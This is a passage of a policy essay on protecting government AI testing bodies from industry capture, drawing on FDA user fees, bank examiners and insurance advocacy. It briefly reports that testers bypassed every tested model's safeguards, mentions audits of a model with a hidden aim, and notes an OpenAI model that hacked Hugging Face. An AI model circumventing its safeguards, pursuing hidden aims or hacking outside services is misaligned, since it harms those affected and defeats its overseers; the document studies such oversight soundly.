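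The British institute's findings are also easier to see than CAISI's. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about the skill of CAISI's staff, because CAISI may have reported faults only in private or in classified form. The published findings do suggest that developers see some value in showing customers that an outside tester found real problems, which fits the credibility argument. But a company can delay publishing a fault until it has fixed it, and we don't know what it leaves out.

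The institute also publishes its own research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that staff found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. The safeguards were improving, however. For one kind of biological misuse, experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later.

The British institute is at least as close to its government as critics fear the American one is becoming. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became the institute's interim director. A tester can evidently be close to the government and still publish, and it matters more whether ministers want people to see the results.

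British ministers may find that easier than American ones, because most of the leading developers are American. London-based Google DeepMind is the main exception. But Britain's institute is not free of industry influence, because the country competes for AI investment and its government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2025 ministers changed the word "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and moved its focus away from bias and freedom of speech. The British case shows that a tester can be well funded without AI companies as its main political defenders, but the institute needed a government that wanted to pay for it.

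### When industry support is the better bet

Whether a testing body should accept the companies' support depends on how likely it is to survive without it. In an invented example, a strict tester catches eight of every ten serious faults, and industry support would give it an 80% chance of still being open in five years. If its chance without support is only 30%, it can expect to catch 2.4 faults in ten at that point, counting the possibility that it has closed. A supported tester does better as long as it catches more than three in ten while it is open. If the chance without support is 70%, the supported tester has to catch more than seven in ten to do better.

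The supported tester has to be stricter if a government test leads outside researchers to stop looking for faults. If those researchers would otherwise catch two in ten faults, then in the case with a 30% chance of survival, the supported tester has to catch more than about four in ten instead of three.

Industry support is therefore the better bet for a new body with few other allies, especially if several competing companies provide it and outsiders can check whether the tests are strict. OTA might have survived with such support. Industry support is a bad bet when one company does most of the lobbying, when the results are secret, or when the companies mainly want an official test to protect them from courts and state laws. The staff can then become less strict without the companies losing anything they value.

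The US center now has supporters in both parties, and the administration has asked for more money for it. It would probably survive if some of the companies turned against it, so its managers have little reason to soften a finding to keep a company happy. They should still welcome the companies' help with the budget. But as long as the White House keeps most of the center's reports from the public, outsiders can't tell whether the center goes easy on the companies in return.

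## Which rules weaken the companies' hold on a testing body?

No law required the center to publish its reports, so the White House could keep them from the public. Congress could require publication. Companies influence a testing body mostly through its budget, its access to models and its staff's careers, and Congress could also remove some of that influence. The body's managers would then have less to lose when they report a serious fault in a company's model.

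In her article *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow looked for design rules that make it harder for an industry to capture an agency.

### Why formal independence often fails

American lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can't dismiss its leaders without good cause, such as neglect of duty. Such an agency often has several commissioners instead of a single head. White House officials traditionally didn't review its rules, but President Trump ordered such reviews in February 2025. Barkow doubted that these protections do much against industry pressure. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, summarises her evidence that many agencies with all the usual protections still gave in to it, and that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had relied on the protections and remained a weak regulator.

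Formal independence limits the president's control over an agency, but it doesn't stop a company from withholding information, lobbying the subcommittee that sets the agency's budget, or offering an official a job. The railways even defended the Interstate Commerce Commission's independence, because the commission favoured them and independence kept presidents from interfering with it.

Barkow therefore turned to features that lawyers had mostly ignored. *Designing Agency Independence* (Metzger, 2011) picks out guaranteed funding, limits on taking jobs with regulated companies, and the power to publish information. Barkow also suggested sharing authority with other federal agencies or the states, and requiring leaders to have relevant expertise.

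Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, admired the list but pointed out that nothing on it reduces an industry's incentive to capture its regulator. He also doubted that Congress would often redesign an existing agency, since few voters would notice and the industry would object. Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed the research on how regulators' structure affects their behaviour and concluded that the same formal protections work differently depending on the politics around an agency and how easily its staff move to other jobs. A rule that protects another agency may therefore protect an AI testing body less well.

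### Three ways to pay for testing

A company's help with the budget matters most when managers have to ask for money often.

| How the money arrives | When companies can press for a cut | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Every year | The money runs out |
| Fee set by a permanent formula | Only by getting Congress to change the law | The money keeps coming |
| Fee renegotiated with the industry | At each renewal | The power to charge the fee expires |

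The US center depends on yearly appropriations, so lobbyists could put pressure on it through its budget, as Fannie Mae's lobbyists did with that company's regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States, has since 1992 collected fees from drug makers towards the cost of reviewing their products. A formula sets the fees, but the law that authorizes them expires every five years.

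In 2008 fees paid for about half of the FDA's drug reviews. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, they paid for 77% of the $1.76 billion that the agency spent on reviews in fiscal 2025. An agency that gets most of its money from the companies it judges sounds thoroughly captured, but the formula removes some of the danger:

- The FDA works out a total for the year from the previous year's total, inflation and a few adjustments for staff and workload.
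- It raises 80% of the total from yearly fees on medicines already on the market, which came to about $404,000 per product in 2025.
- It raises the other 20% from applications. A company pays its fee, about $4.3 million for a full application in 2025, when it applies and not when it gets approval.
- The money goes into a common pool, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular company.

A drug maker can't withhold a fee to punish the FDA for rejecting its product. The FDA also gains little revenue by approving one more drug, because it would mostly divide the same total in fees among more products.

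The companies can influence the terms of the FDA's fee program when it comes up for renewal every five years. FDA officials negotiate with the industry over a "commitment letter", which sets out the fees and how fast the agency promises to work. The FDA consults patient groups and others separately, and Congress then has to pass a law. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counts 127 negotiating sessions for the current round. The FDA published the draft letter in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. If Congress hasn't passed the law by the end of September 2027, the FDA loses the power to collect the fees.

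The companies used these talks to question how the agency runs itself. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry negotiators asked in February why spending on review staff had risen in a year of job cuts. The draft would lower the base for the fees by a net $48.3 million, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). In another apparent concession, a proposed $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trials abroad had become a $2 million discount for running them at home, BioCentury reports in *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

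Every five years, the FDA has to reach an agreement with the companies it regulates to keep most of its review budget. The draft terms don't require reviewers to overlook a dangerous drug, and the administration had its own reasons to cut costs. The arrangement does keep the industry's support. BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association, has backed the draft and urged Congress to renew the fees on time.

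Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect them only if its general appropriation, and the public money it spends on drug reviews, stay above their 1997 levels after adjusting for inflation. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, warns that deep budget cuts could therefore endanger the fees. In 2025, Congress could have cut the general appropriation by 55%, or the FDA could have cut its public spending on reviews by 28%, before reaching the minimum. The rule thus gives little protection against a moderate cut, and after a very deep one the agency would lose its fees too.

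Fees did not protect the FDA from the president either. His administration eliminated 3,500 of the agency's posts in 2025, nearly a fifth of its workforce. Staff time spent on drug review rose from the equivalent of 5,001 full-time posts to 5,153 in fiscal 2025, so drug review may have suffered less than the rest of the agency. But the cuts came partway through that year, so later figures may be lower.

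A permanent funding formula would weaken the companies' hold on an AI tester more than either alternative. Suppose Congress wanted $100 million a year and divided it among frontier developers in proportion to their revenue from AI. A company with 40% of that revenue would owe $40 million regardless of what the tester's last report said. The law would have to tie the fee to selling a model in the United States. If it tied the fee to the choice of tester, a developer could move its money to another body, as Washington Mutual could have done.

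Such a formula would make it harder for Congress to discipline a lazy or incompetent tester. The body's own leaders could also decline to collect its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump declined to ask for the next instalment. The large developers could easily afford a fee, and Google has already proposed that the industry pay for a standards body. But they would probably press for regular renewals of the fee, for the same reasons that drug makers value theirs.

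### What deadlines did to drug reviews

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet these deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

Daniel Carpenter, who later edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with David Moss, investigated whether the hurry led to safety problems. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

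| Version of the study | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| First, March 2008 | 14% had a safety problem | 3% |
| Revised, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The FDA found mistakes in the first version of Carpenter's study. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He released his data and a 151-page memo. The corrections lowered the ratio between the two groups to three, from nearly five.

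The percentages are based on few drugs, about 13 near the deadline and 11 among the rest. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2 to 18 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be small.

A more serious objection is that the deadline may do no harm, because difficult drugs may take longer to review. If a drug's evidence is mixed, reviewers are more likely to spend extra months on it and finish close to the deadline, and the drug is more likely to cause trouble later even without a deadline.

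Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's drug decisions pile up before deadlines, and that approvals made just before a deadline are linked with higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had some interest in clearing the agency, as Carpenter had in defending his result.

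A third group, Cohen, Gurun and Li, looked at time pressure without official deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). They found that drug approvals in many countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. December alone accounts for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

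This makes it more plausible that rushing causes mistakes, although reviewers might also leave hard cases until the end of the year. It also weakens the case against the industry's deadlines in particular, because officials evidently hurry to meet targets that no company negotiated. Time pressure probably makes reviews somewhat worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

### When an AI tester runs late

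Under OpenAI's proposed deadline, a developer could release its model if the testing body missed the deadline, whereas a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses one. The testing body's staff would therefore have less reason than drug reviewers to rush an approval, because release would not require one. But they might run out of time before finding a fault, and the developer would benefit from any delay in their work.

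Suppose the law allows 30 days for testing, and the staff have to stop work five times to ask the developer a question. If the developer takes three days to answer each one, the staff lose half their time. Congress could remove the advantage of replying slowly by pausing the deadline while the staff wait for an answer. Slow replies would then delay the developer's own launch, and a company that answered promptly would lose nothing.

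The law could also let the staff extend a test once if they publish their reason. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a discretionary extension of this sort in the draft agreement on drug fees. If the time still ran out, the developer could release the model with a public notice that the government had not finished testing it, so the company could not present an unfinished test as a pass. The staff would have to complete the test afterwards.

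A stricter law would hold back every model until its test was complete. That would protect the public from a rushed test, but an underfunded office could then block harmless products by being slow. Congress could limit the hold to models in which the staff had reported a serious fault before the deadline. OpenAI would probably oppose even that, since it wants developers to decide about releases.

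Carpenter preferred hiring more reviewers to setting deadlines. More staff would also help an AI testing body, and would be easier for the companies to support because their models would finish testing sooner.

### A right to the model and a duty to test it

As long as access to models is voluntary, a developer can treat it as a favour and expect something in return. A law could instead require every frontier developer to give the testing body access to a model a fixed number of days before release. To be of much use, the law would have to cover a version without safeguards, enough computing time to test it properly, and the developer's own test results. Otherwise a company could comply by providing the same limited access as an ordinary customer gets.

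Earlier cases suggest that a right to compel access matters. OFHEO exposed Fannie Mae's lobbying by demanding internal records, and the Justice Department obtained the railways' agreement the same way. When teams audited a model with a hidden aim, only the team with an ordinary customer's access failed to find it. But none of these cases shows how much more a tester would find if access became compulsory and nothing else changed.

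A right of access is not enough if the testing body's managers can choose not to use it. They might skip an ally's model, or test it after the launch, and blame a lack of time. A legal duty to test every model above a set level of ability would remove that choice. Managers could also truthfully tell an angry executive that the law required the test.

Federal and state bank examiners have a duty to examine each bank on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't put off an examination by having friends in Congress. They still differed greatly in how strict they were, which shows that a duty to examine doesn't guarantee a thorough examination.

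Obernolte's bill, as it appears in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the center's director to evaluate important American and foreign models. But the bill sets no timetable, and American developers would give access through voluntary agreements, so a developer could make this duty hard to carry out.

Compulsory testing costs money, and a testing body with too few staff would have to run shallow tests or fall behind. The law should cover only the most capable models, or let the budget rise with the number of tests. OpenAI already accepts mandatory evaluation, and applying the same rule to every developer would reassure each one that its competitors weren't avoiding the tests. Companies would worry more about leaks, because the models and the results are trade secrets.

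### Publication without a veto

If the testing body must publish its report by a fixed date, such as 60 days after the test ends, everyone knows that the report will come out. A company then gains less by pressing the body's managers to keep a fault quiet, and the managers gain less by offering to do so. Publication has to be the default, because a director who merely has permission to publish can still be persuaded to wait.

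The House bill lets the center's director publish an evaluation but doesn't require it. The center could not publish information a company provided unless the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. It isn't clear whether a test result would count as information provided by the company. If a developer's lawyers argued that everything the staff learned came from a model the company had lent them, the consent rule could let the developer block publication of the results.

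The center's recent work shows how a testing body can use its discretion. Since the June order, NIST has listed at least two published assessments of Chinese models, one of Kimi K3 and one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full. Suppose the staff find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. The public version could leave out the prompt but still give the model's name and the kind of danger, and say how serious it was and whether the company had fixed it. Cleared members of Congress could read the rest. Software researchers often similarly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details.

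The developer should see a draft of the report, because it may know that the staff used the wrong settings, but it should not be able to block publication. The Government Accountability Office has a tested procedure in which it sends a draft to the agency it examined, corrects mistakes, and prints the agency's reply with the final report so that readers can judge the disagreement for themselves.

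Officials who want to hide an embarrassing report might call it a security risk. A law could make that harder by requiring them to give a written reason for each deletion and letting someone outside the testing body review it. It could also require them to at least disclose that a test took place.

Most of the evidence for publishing findings comes from cases where secrecy did harm, such as the confidential fire test of cladding in 2001. But findings can have an effect without being published. In Gujarat, better reports reduced pollution even though they went only to the regulator. Publication matters more for a body like the US center, which can't impose penalties. Developers would complain about bad headlines, but those that did well could advertise the result, and some companies already include the British institute's findings in their own documents.

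### Jobs after government

Under a cooling-off period, officials who leave must wait a year or two before working for the companies they tested. The wait makes a future job offer less attractive, so testers have less reason to be agreeable. Barkow included such limits in her list, but there is little direct evidence that they make regulators stricter. The study of American banks found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

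Rules on later employment also need somebody to enforce them. Bagley cites a 2010 report by the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The inspector general found that a former employee had apparently broken existing ethics rules by working on a matter they had previously handled for the government.

A strict ban could do more harm than good in AI. Only a few companies need these specialists, so a two-year ban on working for any of them could mean two years outside the field, and many of the best candidates would refuse the job. The House bill would let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's salary. That would help, but the top AI companies would still pay more.

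A paid break would be fairer. If three experts left each year and the center paid each $250,000 to stay out of the industry for 12 months, it would spend $750,000 a year, or 7.5% of its $10 million appropriation. That would be expensive without a larger budget. A cheaper rule would bar staff from testing models made by a recent employer or by a company with which they were discussing a job. Managers could still assign them other work.

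Neither rule would give the companies much reason to withdraw their support. They might even welcome a limit on how soon a competitor could hire someone who had just tested their model.

### Protection from dismissal

Until 2026, Congress could have barred the president from dismissing a testing commission's members without cause, a protection that lawyers associate with independence. On 29 June that year, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president needs no cause to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to restrict such dismissals.

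The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

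The Court did not fully define executive power, but it did state that an agency exercises it when carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A body that tests models by agreement and publishes the results might argue that it does not do this. That argument would be much weaker if Congress gave the body the right to demand a model, because it would then be exercising power over a company. The powers that would free a tester from the companies would therefore tend to put its leaders more firmly under the president's control.

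The ruling is less clear about lower-ranking government employees. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head, or what should happen to ordinary civil servants' job protections. The first question could matter for the center, because the House bill would have its director appointed through the Commerce Department.

Protecting ordinary testers may be more useful than protecting their director, because they run the tests and write the first draft of the report. An employee who can't lose their job over an awkward finding is freer to report it. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the president, argues in *Tales From the Swamp* that such protections let career staff resist elected leaders. It cites Labor Department lawyers who claimed to need a year for a rule that the institute thinks one competent lawyer could have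 drafted in two or three weeks. Congress could protect staff from dismissal over their findings while leaving managers free to dismiss them for slow or poor work.

Congress can also protect an agency's decisions instead of its officials. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests that clearer statutes, more disclosure and stricter procedures could replace some of the lost protection. The Congressional Research Service lists other options, including Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. For a testing body, a supermajority requirement would work best for decisions to withhold a report. If publishing a report required a supermajority, a few vacancies could prevent it.

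The companies have little to lose if the center is protected from the president, and they might welcome the stability after it lost two directors in 2026. But they were reluctant to quarrel publicly with the White House over the center's publications, and they might not fight for this protection either.

### Separating testing from promotion

An agency that has to help an industry grow will find it awkward to report that the industry's main product is dangerous. The US center has been in this position more clearly since 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a new focus on the potential of commercial AI alongside the testing. The House bill would write a similar mix of duties into law by having the center both measure AI's risks and support American leadership in the field.

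Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987, though we can't know whether the old one would have done the same.

Aviation is a less encouraging example. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission in 1996, but two decades later the agency's managers were still siding with Boeing against their own specialists. The new mission didn't reduce the agency's reliance on Boeing's engineers. Formally separating testing from promotion removes an official excuse for leniency, but a tester may still sympathise with an industry it works with every day.

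For the US center, a modest version would leave it in NIST and move its work on foreign regulation and American competitiveness to another Commerce Department office. The two kinds of work would be somewhat harder to coordinate. The center might also lose political support, because part of its appeal to both parties is that it helps American companies, and it could be left only delivering bad news about them. The companies would lose a convenient contact in government, although another office could take over that role.

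### A second body that investigates failures

The people who missed a fault are badly placed to explain why they missed it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but doesn't approve vehicles, so it can criticise both the manufacturer and the regulator without having to defend an approval of its own. After a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, the board blamed Boeing's failures and also found the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight ineffective.

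An equivalent for AI would examine serious incidents and investigate what the testing body had known. Its investigators would need the company's records and the testing body's drafts, messages and raw results to see whether staff had missed the fault, lacked the time to find it, or reported it to a manager who removed it from the report. Managers would also have a stronger reason not to soften a first draft if they expected investigators to read it.

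Bagley made a broader proposal, for a small body that would look for capture throughout the federal government. He used the pipeline safety agency to show why detecting capture takes skill. Seven people had just died in a gas explosion in California, and the agency had faced criticism for years. It might have been captured, but it might also have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, or state regulators might have been the real problem. An investigator would have to find out what the industry and the agency had each done, and whether the agency would have acted differently without the industry's pressure.

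Bagley considered leaving this to existing investigators but saw gaps. The Government Accountability Office mostly works at the request of congressional committees, whose members may be helping the industry. Inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste inside each department, can see almost any document but tend not to ask why a regulator was lenient. Bagley thought them fiercely independent in 2010, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once in January 2025.

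AI also has no equivalent of a plane crash, which nobody can overlook. If a company's model helped with an attack, investigators might never find out, so they would have to open some of the tester's files without waiting for an accident. Suppose the tester completes 40 evaluations a year and its managers soften four of the reports. Investigators who reopened five files at random would have a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four.

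The second body would compete with the first for scarce experts and would need its own budget. The companies might accept it more readily if it followed another of the NTSB's rules, under which nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The companies would then face less legal risk in being candid, but people harmed by a model would have to prove their case with other evidence.

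### Which rules have the best evidence

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence here, and it supports random assignment, a common pool of money and repeat checks. The other rules are ranked below, starting with the best supported. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle places are close.

| Rule | Best evidence | Protection from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines that don't reward delay | Several statistical studies of drug approvals, with disputed results | Little |
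| A right of access and a duty to test | Histories of regulators with and without access | Mixed |
| A second investigator | The record of transport investigations | Some, if its leaders are secure |
| Publication by default | Cases in which secrecy hid faults | Strong, if officials can't misuse the security exception |
| Fees set by a permanent formula | The FDA's experience, plus failures of other designs | Good against budget cuts, poor against a hostile director |
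| Separating testing from promotion | Two cases that point in different directions | Little |
| Protection from dismissal | Many independent agencies still gave in to industry | Good in principle, but the Supreme Court has removed much of it |
| Cooling-off periods | Almost none on strictness | None |

Someone who feared the White House more than the companies would rank these rules differently, putting publication and permanent funding first. Neither has been tested on an AI body.

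A few of these rules could increase political control of the tester. If Congress gives the tester a right to demand models, a president who can dismiss its director could use that right against a company he dislikes. A president could also choose a second investigator who would punish testers for unwelcome findings. Strict limits on hiring company employees, or on staff returning to companies, would leave more posts to people whose main qualification is loyalty. If Congress replaced fees with yearly appropriations to keep company money out, the tester would depend more on the committees that the companies already lobby.

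Congress can reduce these risks by leaving the director fewer choices. If the law fixed which models to test, how long a test could take and when the report had to come out, both a company and a president would have less to ask the director for.

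## Which other defenders could balance the AI companies?

A legal duty to test models and publish the results only helps while Congress keeps the law and funds the work, so a testing body still needs political defenders. The mix of defenders matters more than whether it includes AI companies. Suppose a body must keep at least half of its political support to keep its budget. If AI companies provide 80% of that support, they can end its funding by withdrawing together, but they can't if they provide only 40%. A body with no industry allies is just as exposed if one minister or one committee provides the 80%.

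Different kinds of supporters also react differently to the same report. A finding that angers a developer may please a consumer group, or a hospital that was about to buy the model. If all the supporters are developers, the testing body's managers get no approval from other groups to offset the anger.

### How a government chemist built his own support

Daniel Carpenter found in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that some American officials gained freedom from politicians and industries, and that to do so they needed goals of their own, staff who could do what nobody else could, and a good reputation with many different groups. Politicians then deferred to them because overruling them would have offended too many people. No single group could control such an agency by threatening to withdraw its support. According to Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012),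 these officials were often mid-level bureau chiefs, and they built networks that included farmers, academics and businesses.

One of them was Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883. His office was much like the US center. It had a laboratory but very little power over what shops sold, and it belonged to a department that existed to help producers. Wiley's chemists tested food for cheap or harmful additives and published what they found. From late 1902 he fed measured doses of preservatives such as borax to a dozen healthy volunteers, whom the newspapers called the Poison Squad.

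Wiley spent years giving talks to women's clubs and working with doctors and state food chemists. His business allies included Heinz, which was learning to make ketchup without preservatives, and distillers of straight whiskey, who wanted the law to stop competitors from passing off blends as straight whiskey. The blenders and the makers of patent medicines opposed him. Congress had let similar bills die for about 25 years, but in June 1906, after a scandal over meatpacking, it passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, with a House vote of 241 to 17. The law assigned Wiley's bureau to examine food and drugs for violations.

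Wiley's supporters were less able to protect him once he began to enforce the law. When he tried to stop manufacturers from using benzoate of soda and saccharin, they complained to President Theodore Roosevelt, who in 1908 appointed a board of outside scientists to review such cases. Wiley resigned in 1912. The historians Clayton Coppin and Jack High argue in *The Politics of Purity* (1999) that businesses had used him against their competitors, and his hard line on blended whiskey did suit the distillers who had backed him. A broad coalition evidently doesn't stop individual members from getting favours.

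Carpenter studied only a few departments, and a competent agency might win both supporters and freedom without one causing the other. Still, Wiley's career suggests another drawback of the 2026 order that stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on leading models. Wiley won over clubs and doctors by showing them what he had found, and CAISI can hardly build a reputation that way if people never see its work.

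### Giving an outside group a seat

Supporters who only write letters may not know when a tester has gone soft. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed giving one of them a formal role, an arrangement they called tripartism because it adds a third party to the regulator and the company. The third party would be a public-interest group with these rights:

- access to all the information that the regulator has
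- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate
- the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested a trade union for workplace safety, and thought car-rental firms might be suitable for a law on car quality.

They based their argument on a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company either cooperates with a pollution rule or evades it, and the regulator enforces it either flexibly or strictly. The table gives the pollution removed each year and the cost to the company in Scholz's example.

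| | Flexible regulator | Regulator who goes by the book |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The company does best if it evades the rule and the regulator stays flexible anyway. Compared with mutual cooperation, this saves the company $1 million and halves the pollution removed. The company would therefore pay up to $1 million to win the regulator over. Suppose this costs $300,000, an invented figure, and that winning over any group with the right to sue costs the same. With no such group, the company comes out $700,000 ahead. With three groups, it would have to win over all four organisations, because any group that held out could still take it to court. That would cost $1.2 million, which is more than the company stands to gain.

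With a single group, the company would spend $600,000 and still profit. Ayres and Braithwaite still usually had a single group in mind, because too many voices could make negotiation impossible. They relied on other groups, and on rivals within the chosen one, to replace captured representatives. Their model therefore predicts gains mainly when regulators are letting companies get away with evasion, the group is well informed, and someone else is ready to replace it. A group without money or technical advice would achieve little, so they wanted the state to fund the group and pay for its advice.

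The same table shows why a group might be obstructive. Strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether or not the company cooperates, so a group that can't tell which is happening will always demand the harshest treatment. The company then has less reason to cooperate. Some leaders may also prefer a dramatic defeat that pleases their donors to a dull agreement that works. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups to become more reasonable once they had information and real influence.

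Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that their case was purely theoretical, and the evidence they discussed seemed to count against it. Scholz had compared 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement worked less well where workers were more involved. They replied that weak enforcement might have caused the workers' complaints, and that a right to complain is much weaker than a right to take part in negotiations. The article *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they didn't take the subtler kinds of interest-group influence seriously enough.

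A right to sue developers would be of little use at the US center because the center enforces no rules. A group might instead ask a court to order the release of a late report. Access to information would be harder to arrange. Some findings would help an attacker, so the group's experts would need security clearances and could not tell their own members what they had read. But members and rivals are supposed to notice when a representative has been captured. A partial solution would be to let the cleared experts say publicly only whether the center's public summary fairly describes the full report.

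### Advocates on the public payroll

American insurance regulators have tried something similar for decades. *Preventing Capture through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (Schwarcz, 2013) distinguishes government offices that represent consumers before a regulator from programmes that help private groups take part.

Texas has an office of the former kind, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC), which has been an independent agency since 1991. According to OPIC, its staff review insurers' rates and policy forms, and can file formal objections and intervene in rate hearings. Such an office needs defenders too. In 2008 the staff of a state commission that reviews agencies recommended abolishing OPIC and moving its work into the insurance department it was supposed to challenge, but Insurance Journal (2008) reports that the commission declined.

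The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings the state regulators together, runs a programme of the latter kind. It began in 1992, and NAIC lists 23 funded consumer representatives for 2026. Insurance Journal's *35 Insurance Consumer Representatives Named as NAIC Liaisons* (2016) says that the association funded them that year by paying their travel expenses. PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) reports a complaint made in late 2009 by Mr. Birnbaum, one of the consumer advocates, that over a thousand industry representatives took part in the association's work, many of them former regulators. If the industry still sent as many, there would be about 43 of them for each funded consumer representative.

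Schwarcz still saw promise in several of these programmes. *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (2013) reports his conclusion that the two most successful forms could work especially well together. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter summarise his conditions for success: the representatives need a shared purpose and focus, and their organisations need legitimacy and expertise.

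AI groups seldom have both technical skill and a reputation for independence. The best outside testers often know the companies well, and opponents hold this against them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also attacked people at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded AI safety. METR investigated how OpenAI's model came to hack Hugging Face, and one of its lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Consumer and family groups are less open to this objection, but few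 of them could check a test of a model's ability to design a pathogen.

A public advocate's office could employ specialists and work with the groups the public trusts. Ten people at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, a quarter of the center's 2026 appropriation. The office would need a broad mandate. McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011) point out in *Regulatory Contrarians* that official consumer representatives in finance have been confined to consumer protection and services. An AI advocate with the same limits could object to a chatbot that misleads its users but might have no say on a model that helps a user attack other people.

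### Insurers who pay for crash tests

Unlike salaried advocates, some businesses lose money when a safety test is too lenient. Wansley (2015) argues in *Virtuous Capture* that governments should strengthen such businesses and let them lobby for stricter rules out of self-interest. His examples include insurers, who have long campaigned for tougher building codes.

Insurers don't want accidents to disappear, because they sell protection against them, but they profit when claims turn out lower than they expected when they set premiums. If an insurer expects to pay out $70 million in a year and a new safety rule cuts claims by 10% in the middle of the policy period, the insurer keeps up to $7 million more until competition forces premiums down. Insurers also like risks they can predict. Wansley cites research suggesting that they wanted air bags partly because air bags replace claims for severe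 injuries, for which a jury might award almost any sum, with car repair bills.

Carmakers opposed mandatory air bags and argued that seat belts were cheaper. Insurers pressed for the rule anyway, sued when the Reagan administration withdrew it, and won in 1983. They could afford a long fight. The insurance industry as a whole spent more than $154 million on federal lobbying in 2013, according to Wansley.

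Car insurers also fund their own tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which their associations founded in 1959. The institute normally buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings. Carmakers can't stop a test by withholding a fee or a car, but many advertise a good result.

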